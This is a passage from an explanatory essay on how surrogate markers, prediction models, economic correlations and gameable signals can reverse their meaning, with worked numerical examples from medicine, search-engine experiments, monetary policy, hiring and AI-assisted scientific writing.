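Yet the surrogate seems to predict the outcome well. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = −0.3T + 1.5U. The correlation between S and Y is about 0.85 over all patients. Within either group T is constant, so S and Y vary only with U, and their correlation is exactly 1. In data on untreated patients, each extra unit of S goes with 1.5 extra units of Y. A researcher relying on those data would expect the treatment to add 1.5 to the outcome, but it subtracts 0.3.

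Missing the side path accounts for 0.8 of the researcher's error of 1.8. The other 1.0 comes from confounding, because U raises both S and Y, which makes the surrogate look three times as helpful as it is.

Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, distinguish whether a marker tracks the outcome from patient to patient from whether it predicts, across trials, a treatment's average effect on the outcome. Here S tracks the outcome perfectly within each group but gives the wrong sign for this treatment's average effect.

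A side path also matters more if its harm grows with the benefit. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* discusses cancer drugs with a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. A larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict a larger gain in survival if the toxicity is unrelated to the drug's effect on the surrogate, but it may bring no gain if the toxicity rises in proportion to the benefit. In the linear model, if doubling the dose doubles every effect of the treatment, the surrogate rises by 2 instead of 1 and the outcome falls by 0.6 instead of 0.3.

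### Confounding without a side path

Now replace the second equation with

Y = −0.3S + 1.8U.

The treatment now affects the outcome only by raising the surrogate, which is itself harmful. But substituting for S again gives Y = −0.3T + 1.5U, so every patient has the same surrogate and outcome as before. We therefore can't determine which model is right from any amount of data on T, S and Y, even though raising S directly would help patients in one and hurt them in the other. Randomizing the treatment doesn't solve this, because the surrogate is still not randomly assigned.

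In this second model, people are wrong to think that the surrogate is beneficial. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007), the paper that named the surrogate paradox, describes a more surprising possibility. A treatment can improve the surrogate on average, and the surrogate can improve the outcome on average, yet the treatment can still do harm without any side path.

Yin and colleagues reproduce their numerical example, which is loosely based on the arrhythmia drugs. The table applies the example's invented numbers to 1,000 patients. Of these, 700 can survive without control of their extra beats ("robust") and 300 cannot ("fragile").

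| | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 700 | 300 |
| Beats under control without treatment | 14 | 294 |
| Beats under control with treatment | 693 | 237 |
| Survival if beats are under control | 99% | 98% |
| Survival if they are not | 98% | 0% |
| Change in survivors due to treatment | +7 | −56 |

The treatment raises the number of patients whose beats are under control from 308 to 930. Control also helps patients on average, since survival would be 30 percentage points higher if everyone had it than if nobody did. But the treatment mostly brings control to robust patients, who hardly need it, and takes it away from some of the fragile patients, who die without it. As a result, the number of survivors falls from 974 to 925.

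Robustness is the confounder here because it affects both the surrogate and the outcome. It also changes how the treatment works, so multiplying the two average effects gives the wrong sign. Yin and colleagues note that without such a confounder or a side path, the treatment's effect on the outcome would equal that product.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Before 2007, statisticians had proposed several definitions of a good surrogate. One of the most demanding, the "strong surrogate", requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The robust and fragile patients meet that requirement, so it doesn't rule out the paradox. Chen, Geng and Jia showed that the other leading definitions don't either.

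In 2013, the statistician Tyler VanderWeele discussed conditions that would exclude it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of possible surrogates in the eye, gives them as three questions to ask about a surrogate:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate?
- Might confounding explain why the surrogate goes with better outcomes?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

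If the answer to each is "probably not", we can be more confident in the surrogate, though the review acknowledges that this judgement is subjective. The two linear models show why trial data alone can't settle the first two questions. The third depends on how the same person would respond with and without treatment, and we only see one of these responses.

Another set of conditions, which Hsiao and Parast credit to Wang and Taylor (2002), involves only averages and distributions that a completed trial can measure:

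1. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards. Whatever level one picks, the share of patients above it is at least as large with treatment as without.
2. Among untreated patients, a higher surrogate never goes with a worse average outcome.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, the treated do at least as well on average as the untreated.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the treatment does no harm on average. The argument has two steps. The first gives the untreated group the treated group's surrogate readings but keeps the relation between surrogate and outcome found in untreated patients. The first two conditions ensure that this doesn't lower the average outcome. The second step replaces that relation with the one found in treated patients, which gives the treated group's average outcome. The third condition ensures that this change doesn't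 lower the average either.

Researchers can check the first condition in any trial that measures the surrogate, and the second wherever somebody has followed untreated patients for long enough. To check the third, they need outcomes from treated patients, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Only the third condition fails in the examples. In both linear models, treated patients do worse by 1.8 than untreated patients with the same reading. In the example with 1,000 patients, 97 per cent of untreated patients with uncontrolled beats survive, compared with 10 per cent of treated patients with uncontrolled beats, because nearly all of the latter are fragile.

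An earlier trial may supply the missing outcomes, but Hsiao and colleagues stress that meeting the conditions in that trial protects a new one only if the relation between surrogate and outcome is exactly the same in both. Methods exist for estimating the risk when the relation is only similar. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for avoiding harm, so failing one doesn't prove that a treatment is harmful. If the side path in the first linear model caused 0.4 of harm instead of 0.8, the treatment would help patients by 0.1, but the third condition would still fail.

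For surrogates and outcomes that are simply good or bad, Yin and colleagues derive a test that doesn't require outcome data from treated patients. Its basic form assumes that there is no side path, and it rules out the paradox only if the surrogate's average effect on the outcome is above a threshold, not just positive. One threshold is the share of treated patients with a bad surrogate plus the share of untreated patients with both a good surrogate and a good outcome. For the 1,000 patients, that is 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37. The surrogate's effect is only 0.30, so the test correctly does not rule out the paradox. But using the test requires knowing how much the surrogate affects the outcome, which is hard to determine because of confounding.

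### Harm to some when the average improves

All these conditions concern averages, and a treatment that helps on average may still harm many people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) defines a version of the paradox for individuals. In its simplest form, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody, but the treatment still harms some people.

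Their example is warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with a common heart-rhythm disorder. Preventing a stroke is good for anyone, but warfarin can also cause severe bleeding, so it may kill some people whose stroke risk it has reduced.

In one numerical example, a treatment improves the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points on average but harms 23.5 per cent of people, so it must help 26.5 per cent. A randomized trial would show the average improvement but not the percentages helped and harmed, because each patient is either treated or untreated, never both. A treatment that helps 3 per cent of people and harms nobody would produce the same average improvement.

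The individual paradox can't occur when the surrogate has only two values, good and bad, and there is no side path. If the treatment leaves someone's surrogate unchanged, it leaves their outcome unchanged, and if it improves the surrogate, the outcome can't get worse. Most established criteria for surrogates don't guarantee this. The numerical example satisfies the best known, the Prentice criterion, which requires treatment and outcome to be unrelated among people with the same surrogate reading.

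Ma and colleagues also give a more general definition that allows exceptions at each step. The paradox then occurs if the treatment harms a larger share of people than the two shares of exceptions combined. Under this definition, a surrogate with three levels can fail even without a side path.

### A fault that raised revenue

Software companies also run randomized trials online, assigning each user by chance to the current version of a product or a changed one. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a trial on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10 per cent, and revenue per user by over 30 per cent. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all searches and for its revenue, so by these measures the bug was a large improvement.

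Users who couldn't find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant compared with the ordinary results. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these short-term measures matched the company's long-term goals, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

The bug corresponds to the treatment in the arrhythmia trial, queries and revenue correspond to the surrogates, and the outcome is whether the search engine serves people well enough to keep them. But the arrhythmia trial counted deaths, while Kohavi and colleagues infer the long-term loss from the obviously poor search results. They compare the situation to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers leave.

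To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Satisfied users come back more often, which raises the number of sessions per user, and frustrated users have to search repeatedly, which raises the number of queries per session. The total number of queries can therefore rise for opposite reasons. Even queries per session is hard to interpret alone, because it may fall when people find their answer sooner or when they give up.

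Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the main quantity to increase, and Bing made it a key part of how it judged experiments. The remaining factor, users per month, can't be used to judge an experiment because the design fixes the number of users in each group, so they have to assume that a better search engine will also attract more users.

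## How can a change of policy reverse a signal that nobody is gaming?

A correlation in hospital records depends on what the doctors were doing at the time as well as on the disease. If they treat one kind of patient very thoroughly, those patients do well, but only while the treatment continues. A new policy that changes their treatment can therefore reverse the correlation, even if nobody is trying to influence the readings. Unlike in the surrogate paradox, where a drug changed the proxy, the proxy here can stay the same while outcomes change for people with a given reading.

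### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, one method produced readable rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the records was real. Asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average.

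Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Without intensive care, 20 per cent of the asthmatic patients and 10 per cent of the others would die. Intensive care reduces the risk for asthmatic patients to 5 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Deaths with asthma (100 patients) | Deaths without asthma (900 patients) | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatic patients get intensive care | 5 (5%) | 90 (10%) | 95 |
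| Asthmatic patients go home | 20 (20%) | 90 (10%) | 110 |

A model trained on records from the first policy correctly learns that asthmatic patients die half as often as the others. If the hospital then uses the model to choose whom to send home, it will send the asthmatic patients home first, although they are most at risk without intensive care. Their death rate quadruples, so they now die twice as often as the others. The hospital could give the 100 freed places in intensive care to typical patients without asthma, but only about 10 of them would otherwise have died, so even perfect care would not make up for the 15 extra deaths among the asthmatic patients.

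The records show how likely patients are to die under the usual care. To decide whether to admit a patient, the hospital needs to know how likely that patient is to die at home. Asthma lowers the risk of death under the usual care but raises it at home. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't expose the mistake, because those patients were treated under the same policy.

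Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also get unusually thorough care and so look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could change the weight on asthma by hand. The harm in this case was therefore predicted, and no patient suffered it.

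About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable and more accurate kind of model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 per cent had died. The model again associated asthma with a lower risk of death. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk, and they suspect the cause is the same.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

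A hospital may not notice such a mistake once it starts using a model, because the predictions can get better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this.

In the main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to reserve the treatment for those with the best chance of surviving six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

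Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for those with slow-growing tumours but doubles six-month survival for the others.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 | 0.71 |

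Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and they do even worse because of the prediction. A model retrained on the new records would predict still worse outcomes for them.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The new policy harms a group exactly when it withdraws a treatment that helped that group on average or introduces one that hurts it, regardless of how accurate the model is on past data.

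They also prove that if the treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, and doctors reserve it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC can't fall. If everyone used to get the treatment, the group with the poor forecast now does worse. If no one did, the group with the good forecast now does better. Both changes widen the gap between the groups, and a wider gap makes the outcomes easier to predict. So a higher AUC can mean opposite things, depending on the old policy and on who gets treated now:

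| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with poor forecasts | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with poor forecasts | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers most preventive medicine. If doctors start giving a cholesterol drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, and it works, some of the predicted heart attacks don't happen and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that dropped the model for this reason would lose something useful. The pneumonia records look like an extreme case of the same thing. Doctors rightly thought asthmatic patients were in danger and treated them accordingly, so asthma looks protective in the records.

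Checking calibration helps more. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match the outcomes, so that, for example, 40 per cent of the patients with a 40 per cent forecast survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 20 per cent of those patients survive under the new policy, and a calibration check should reveal the gap. But survival might also have dropped because of some other change at the centre, as in any before-and-after comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, it has made no difference to outcomes, because treatment has changed only where it has no effect.

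They recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This directly measures the effect of using the model.

This evidence comes from theory and simulation, not patient data. In the simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatments helped on average and had no extreme effects. These results make the problem plausible, but they don't measure how common it is. Doctors do sometimes treat patients with poor forecasts less aggressively. In small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores partly to spare such patients treatment that seems futile.

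### Friedman's thermostat

A passenger who knows nothing about cars sees the driver press the accelerator going uphill and ease off going downhill, while the speed hardly changes. The passenger might conclude that the accelerator has no effect on speed. The economist Nick Rowe uses this example to explain what he calls Milton Friedman's thermostat. In a passage quoted by The American Prospect, he points out that if the driver is doing the job right, speed should have zero correlation with either the accelerator or the hills.

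Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that keeps adjusting its output to return a quantity to a set value. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation between the output and the controlled quantity was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. The output's correlation with the outside disturbance was −0.999, even though the disturbance reaches the controller only through its small effects on the controlled quantity.

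With less perfect control, the correlation can have the wrong sign. Suppose that

room temperature = heating + weather + other influences,

where each term is a number of degrees above or below its average, the weather has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the other influences have a standard deviation of 1 degree and are unrelated to the weather. One more degree of heating always makes the room one degree warmer. Now suppose that a thermostat offsets 80 per cent of the weather. The heating is then highest on the coldest days, when the room is still slightly colder than usual, and the correlation between heating and room temperature is −0.71. Anyone who took heavy heating as a sign of a warm room would usually be wrong.

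If a timer replaces the thermostat and runs the heating through the same range of settings regardless of the weather, the correlation between heating and indoor temperature becomes +0.62. The heater works exactly as before, and the sign changes only because a different rule controls it. Improving the thermostat would also shrink the negative correlation, which approaches zero as the thermostat gets closer to offsetting the weather completely.

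*The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes Friedman as writing that the US Federal Reserve seemed to have acquired a thermostat "sometime around 1985". Until then, large swings in the money supply had made prices unstable. Afterwards, the Fed adjusted the money supply to offset changes in output and in velocity (how fast money changes hands), and the correlation between money growth and inflation faded. By the definitions used here, the correlation weakened but did not reverse, and this doesn't show that money had stopped affecting prices.

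A heater that isn't connected to anything will also show no correlation with room temperature. We can tell the two cases apart by looking at the disturbances. If the room stays at 20 degrees through a cold spell, something is heating it. This test is harder to apply to inflation, because a steady rate might mean there was little to offset.

### Inflation and unemployment

People may change their behaviour when a government changes its policy. Much of the economics of the 1960s and 1970s relied on the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The large statistical models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these models could not support any such conclusion, however good their short-term forecasts were.

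His example concerns sellers who see the price in their own market but not the general price level. If their price goes up, they can't be sure whether demand for their product has risen, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices have risen, which isn't. So they produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. For the whole economy,

output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation),

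where s measures how strongly they respond. Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, so everyone expects 2 per cent. In a year with 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above trend. An economist studying these years will find a stable relation between inflation and output. But if the government now aims for 4 per cent every year, sellers come to expect it and output returns to trend. Cochrane (2018), in *friedman 1968 at 50*, quotes Friedman's earlier warning that only accelerating inflation could hold unemployment below its natural level.

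The response s also depends on policy. When the general price level is more erratic, sellers attribute more of a rise in their own price to it. If general and local price movements are equally variable, sellers attribute half of an unexpected price change to their own market. If the variance of general prices then quadruples, they attribute only a fifth to their own market, and the relation between inflation and output gets flatter.

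The sellers in this account only want to know what their own goods are worth, and nobody is trying to outwit the government or distort the statistics. In *friedman 1968 at 50*, Cochrane writes that after Friedman's warning, only inflation rose in the United States until about 1970, and then inflation and unemployment rose together. So in the raw figures, the relationship between the two did change sign for a time.

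That goes further than Lucas's model, in which a lasting rise in inflation has no effect on output. But his model can still fit the raw figures if expectations overshoot. In this invented example, unemployment is always 6 per cent minus the amount by which inflation exceeds expectations.

| Period | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Middle | 6% | 6% | 6% |
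| Late | 9% | 8% | 7% |

Inflation and unemployment rise together, yet in each period an extra point of unexpected inflation would have lowered unemployment by a point. The correlation across periods has reversed even though the effect of unexpected inflation has stayed the same. The real 1970s were more complicated, because jumps in the price of oil pushed up both inflation and unemployment whatever the central banks did.

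The evidence is mixed on whether changes of policy shift the Phillips curve. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith found sizeable shifts in British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. These shifts came when the behaviour of inflation changed, mainly around the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard (1984) found little evidence that the Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979 had directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, although it had clearly affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. I think the curve moved in the 1970s, which made the raw correlation between inflation and unemployment positive for some years. That period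 is only weak evidence that higher inflation itself began to cause unemployment.

### Two ways through a gate

A policy can also reverse a correlation just by changing who is in the data. Suppose a firm gives each of 400 applicants a written test and a trial task. The trial task measures skill well.

| | Good at the task | Poor at the task |
|---|---|---|
| High test score | 130 | 70 |
| Low test score | 70 | 130 |

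Among the applicants, 65 per cent of the high scorers are good at the task, compared with 35 per cent of the low scorers, and the correlation is +0.30. The firm hires everyone who did well on either measure, which excludes only the 130 people who did badly on both. Of the 270 people it hires, 65 per cent of the high scorers are good at the task, compared with all of the low scorers, who couldn't have got in otherwise. The correlation among the people hired is −0.35.

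Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. A firm that checked its test only on its own staff would conclude that low scores are a good sign. If it then hired low scorers without setting the task, only 35 per cent of them would be good at it. The paradox doesn't require a correlation among the applicants. If test and task had been unrelated among them, with 100 people in each cell, the correlation among those hired would still have been −0.5.

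Berkson's paradox could also produce the asthma pattern, if the records cover only patients admitted to hospital. Suppose that 1,000 people catch pneumonia, 100 of them have asthma, and 20 per cent of each group are severely ill. Severe cases have a 30 per cent risk of death and mild cases 2 per cent, whether or not the patient has asthma and wherever they are treated. The hospital admits everyone who is severely ill or has asthma. The admitted patients without asthma are all severe cases, and 30 per cent of them die. The admitted patients with asthma are mostly mild cases, so only 7.6 per cent of that group die. Asthma looks strongly protective in these records, although neither asthma nor the treatment affects the risk of death.

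The doctors on the pneumonia project thought treatment was the main reason, but their view was not based on a measurement. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the case, they said asthmatic patients "probably" went straight to hospital or intensive care, and probably also sought help sooner because they watch their breathing.

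Later studies suggest that access to intensive care can't be the only reason patients with asthma die less often. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* examined intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6 per cent of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4 per cent of those without asthma. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a pooled analysis of Spanish studies of COVID-19, found that the odds of death were 22 per cent lower for patients with asthma, and 27 per cent lower among hospital patients alone. Earlier care or a lower threshold for admission could explain both results, and so could a real difference in how these patients respond to infection.

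Whether asthmatic patients can safely be sent home depends on why their death rate was low. Sending them home would kill many of them if intensive care was keeping them alive, but would do little harm if they were mostly mild cases whom the hospital admitted as a precaution. The recorded death rates could be the same either way. Withholding care from a random half of asthmatic patients would show which explanation is right, but, as Caruana and colleagues note, it usually isn't ethical to randomize care to get better data.

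## How do people who respond to a signal turn it round?

Job applicants, authors and sellers choose much of what others judge them by, and they change it once they learn what counts. Economists call a visible trait that people can change in this way a signal. Asthma is not a signal in this sense, because patients don't choose to have it.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how a signal can stay informative even though everyone would like to send it. In his main example, a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more able worker 2. The employer can see education but not ability, and education in this example makes nobody more productive. Education to level y costs a less able worker y and a more able worker y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y*, and 1 to everyone else.

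A less able worker who meets the education requirement y* is left with 2 − y*, which is less than the 1 available without the education if y* is above 1. A more able worker who meets it is left with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So with any requirement between 1 and 2, only the more able workers get the education, and the employer keeps finding that educated workers are better.

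If y* is 1.5 and a new technology halves the cost for the less able, everyone is left with 1.25 after getting the education, so everyone gets it and it no longer distinguishes anybody. This is why Spence calls it a critical assumption that signalling costs fall as ability rises. Equal costs make the signal useless, but for it to reverse, the less able have to send more of it than the able.

### How much gaming it takes

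Let G be a person's quality, and let h be gaming, meaning whatever the person adds to the reading without adding to quality. The reading is M = G + h, and its covariance with quality is

Cov(M, G) = Var(G) + Cov(h, G).

The variance of G is always positive, so the covariance is negative only if Cov(h, G) is below −Var(G). Dividing by Var(G) gives the same slope condition as for any other discrepancy. Each unit of lower quality must come with more than one extra unit of gaming on average, so the covariance can still be positive when worse people game more.

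The table shows four people under three patterns of gaming.

| Quality | Mild gaming | Reading | Matching | Reading | Heavy gaming | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The variance of quality is 1.25. Under mild gaming, Cov(h, G) is −0.625, so the covariance of reading and quality is 1.25 − 0.625 = 0.625. The readings still put everyone in the right order, even though the worst person games the most. Under heavy gaming, Cov(h, G) is −2.5, so the covariance of reading and quality is −1.25 and the order is exactly reversed.

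Mild gaming still makes the signal less reliable, because it shrinks the gap between the best and worst readings from 3 to 1.5, which random errors can hide more easily. If we add unrelated noise with a variance of 1 to every reading, the correlation between readings and quality is 0.75 without gaming, 0.49 with mild gaming and −0.75 with heavy gaming.

The matching pattern suggests why signals reverse less often than they stop being informative. Someone who wants to pass for the best only needs to look as good as the best, and if everyone manages that, the covariance between the signal and the outcome is zero. For the signal to reverse, the worst people have to send more of it than the best. This might happen because the worst use a tool that produces more of the signal than a skilled person would produce by hand, or because the best stop sending it.

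### Differences in gaming ability

People also differ in how easily they can game a measure, and this need not depend on their quality. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model the reading as

x = η + mβγ,

where η is the person's "natural action" (what they would do if nobody rewarded it), γ is their gaming ability, β is the weight the decision-maker puts on the reading, and m is how easy the measure is to manipulate. If the natural action is the target, gaming adds mβγ.

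Let ρ be the correlation between the natural action and gaming ability, and let t be the spread of the gaming term divided by the spread of the natural action. It follows from their formulas that the correlation between the reading and the natural action is

(1 + ρt) / √(1 + 2ρt + t²).

| Gaming relative to natural spread (t) | ρ = +0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
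| 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.24 | −0.28 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

If people who are good at gaming the measure are no worse than anyone else, raising the stakes can weaken the measure but not reverse it. It reverses only when ρ is negative and t is above 1/|ρ|, which is the same as the slope condition. The correlation never falls below ρ, however large t gets, because a reading made up almost entirely of gaming just measures gaming ability.

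The sign of ρ varies from case to case. Frankel and Kartik think it is plausibly negative for fake product reviews, since sellers unscrupulous enough to buy reviews may also skimp on quality. For school tests they expect it to be positive, because better-off pupils tend to have better preparation and more coaching. If so, coaching could make test scores less informative but could not make a high score a bad sign.

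In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) describe how, as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their ability to game the signal and less about what they would do with nothing at stake. Showing the actions to more observers can have the same effect, because it gives people more reason to game. A credit score may therefore become less useful to lenders when other businesses start using it too.

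The model also bears on how long a reversal can last. Suppose that a decision-maker keeps collecting new data and resetting β to match the slope they show. If this process settles on a positive weight, the covariance between reading and quality must be positive, because the weight is that covariance divided by the variance of the readings. So nobody who keeps checking in this way will go on rewarding a reversed signal. Someone who set the weight once, or who never sees the outcomes, might do so indefinitely. (Frankel and Kartik advise going further and giving such data less weight than the slope suggests.)

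There can also be settled states in which the decision-maker gives the signal a negative weight, marking people down for high readings. By the same formula, these require gaming ability to be positively correlated with quality, so that the best people are also the best at keeping their readings low.

### When the best stop sending the signal

Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, study a more familiar version of this, which they call countersignalling. A job candidate is deciding whether to mention their good school grades in an interview. Candidates have high (900), medium (700) or low (400) productivity, and all but the low ones have good grades. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who recommends every high candidate, half of the medium ones and none of the low ones. Each candidate wants the interviewer to estimate their productivity as high as possible.

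Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium candidates mention their grades. A medium candidate who mentions them gets an estimate of 700. One who keeps quiet gets 900 or 400, depending on the boss, for an average of 650, so a medium candidate does better on average by speaking up. A high candidate can count on the boss and gets 900 by keeping quiet, but only 700 by speaking up. Low candidates would gain 300 by lying, so they stay silent if the expected penalty for getting caught is at least that large. Only medium candidates then mention their grades, as the interviewer believed.

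Whether mentioning grades is a bad sign overall depends on the mix of high and low candidates among those who stay silent. With equal numbers of each, the silent candidates average 650, so those who mention their grades are still better on average. With three high candidates for every low one, the silent candidates average 775 and mentioning grades becomes a bad sign overall, although no candidate has a reason to behave differently. Among candidates with a good recommendation, the silent ones are better in both populations, averaging 900 against 700 for those who mention their grades.

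This doesn't require a perfectly reliable boss. If the boss misjudges a quarter of the high and low candidates, and there are equal numbers of each, a high candidate can still expect 712.5 by keeping quiet. That is only slightly more than 700, and a slightly less reliable boss would erase the difference. Feltovich and colleagues also tested the idea by having people play games with three types of sender. People played almost the same way at first, with or without the extra information. High types then learned to countersignal often when the extra information was available and hardly ever when it was not.

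High candidates have more reason to stay silent about their grades when grades are easy to mention. If mentioning them became so hard that medium candidates gave up, silence would no longer set high candidates apart from medium ones, and high candidates would have to start mentioning their grades again. A technology that makes a signal easier to send can therefore lead more mediocre senders to use it and the best ones to stop.

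### Complex prose in scientific papers

Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose became a bad sign in preprints written with AI help. Their data covered 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

To detect AI help, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023. The originals and rewrites gave them typical word frequencies for human and AI-written abstracts. They classed a later paper as AI-assisted if the word frequencies in its abstract were similar enough to those in the rewrites. The method misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text, and it doesn't directly measure AI use in the rest of the paper.

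They measure complexity by flipping the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score. The result rises with sentence length and syllables per word, so it reflects how dense the prose is rather than how good. For preprints posted since 2023, they measure quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the work by June 2024.

In all three repositories, AI-assisted papers had more complex writing on average, and the link between complexity and publication had opposite signs for AI-assisted papers and other papers. The pattern was the same with syllables per word, the frequency of certain participle clauses, or promotional language in place of the Flesch score. It also remained after adjusting for field and month of posting.

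Publication by June 2024 is a crude measure of quality, especially for papers posted that spring, which had hardly any time to get through peer review. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, using the scores in 28,000 referee reports. Referees scored every submission in the same round, whether or not it was accepted. The slopes again had opposite signs, so publication delays are unlikely to explain the result.

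A harder problem is that referees read the prose as well as the science. If they recognized and disliked florid AI writing, they would give AI-assisted papers with complex prose lower scores even if the research were just as good. Kusumegi and colleagues interpret the pattern as complex language disguising weak work, which is plausible, but both their measures of quality depend on people who had seen the language.

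The study also doesn't show that using AI caused the change. Authors chose whether to use it, and those who did may have differed in other ways. Complexity partly reflects the author's command of the subject in an unassisted paper, but in an assisted one it may reflect how much of the machine's text the author left unchanged. Complexity would then become a bad sign because careless authors revise less.

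An editor who can't tell which papers had AI help sees only the whole pool, which can show a different pattern from either group. In an invented example, half of the unassisted papers and 80 per cent of the assisted ones have complex prose.

| Share published | Simple prose | Complex prose |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted papers | 30% | 40% |
| Assisted papers | 40% | 25% |
| Whole pool, if 20% are assisted | 31% | 36% |
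| Whole pool, if 50% are assisted | 33% | 31% |

When one paper in five is assisted, complex prose is still a good sign overall, though a weaker one. It becomes a bad sign when about 41 per cent are assisted. This happens before assisted papers are a majority because, in this example, they are both more complex and less often published, which adds to the negative relationship between complexity and publication. If assisted papers were published as often as the others on average, the reversal would come later.

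In discussing what editors face, Kusumegi and colleagues describe writing characteristics as "fast becoming uninformative signals", meaning that the signals are weakening. AI-assisted papers have probably become a larger share of the pool since then. Authors who took up AI then posted between 36 and 60 per cent more preprints than similar authors who didn't, depending on the repository, so their share grows even without new adopters. But models have changed since June 2024, and the slope among assisted papers may have changed with them.

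### Job applications on Freelancer.com

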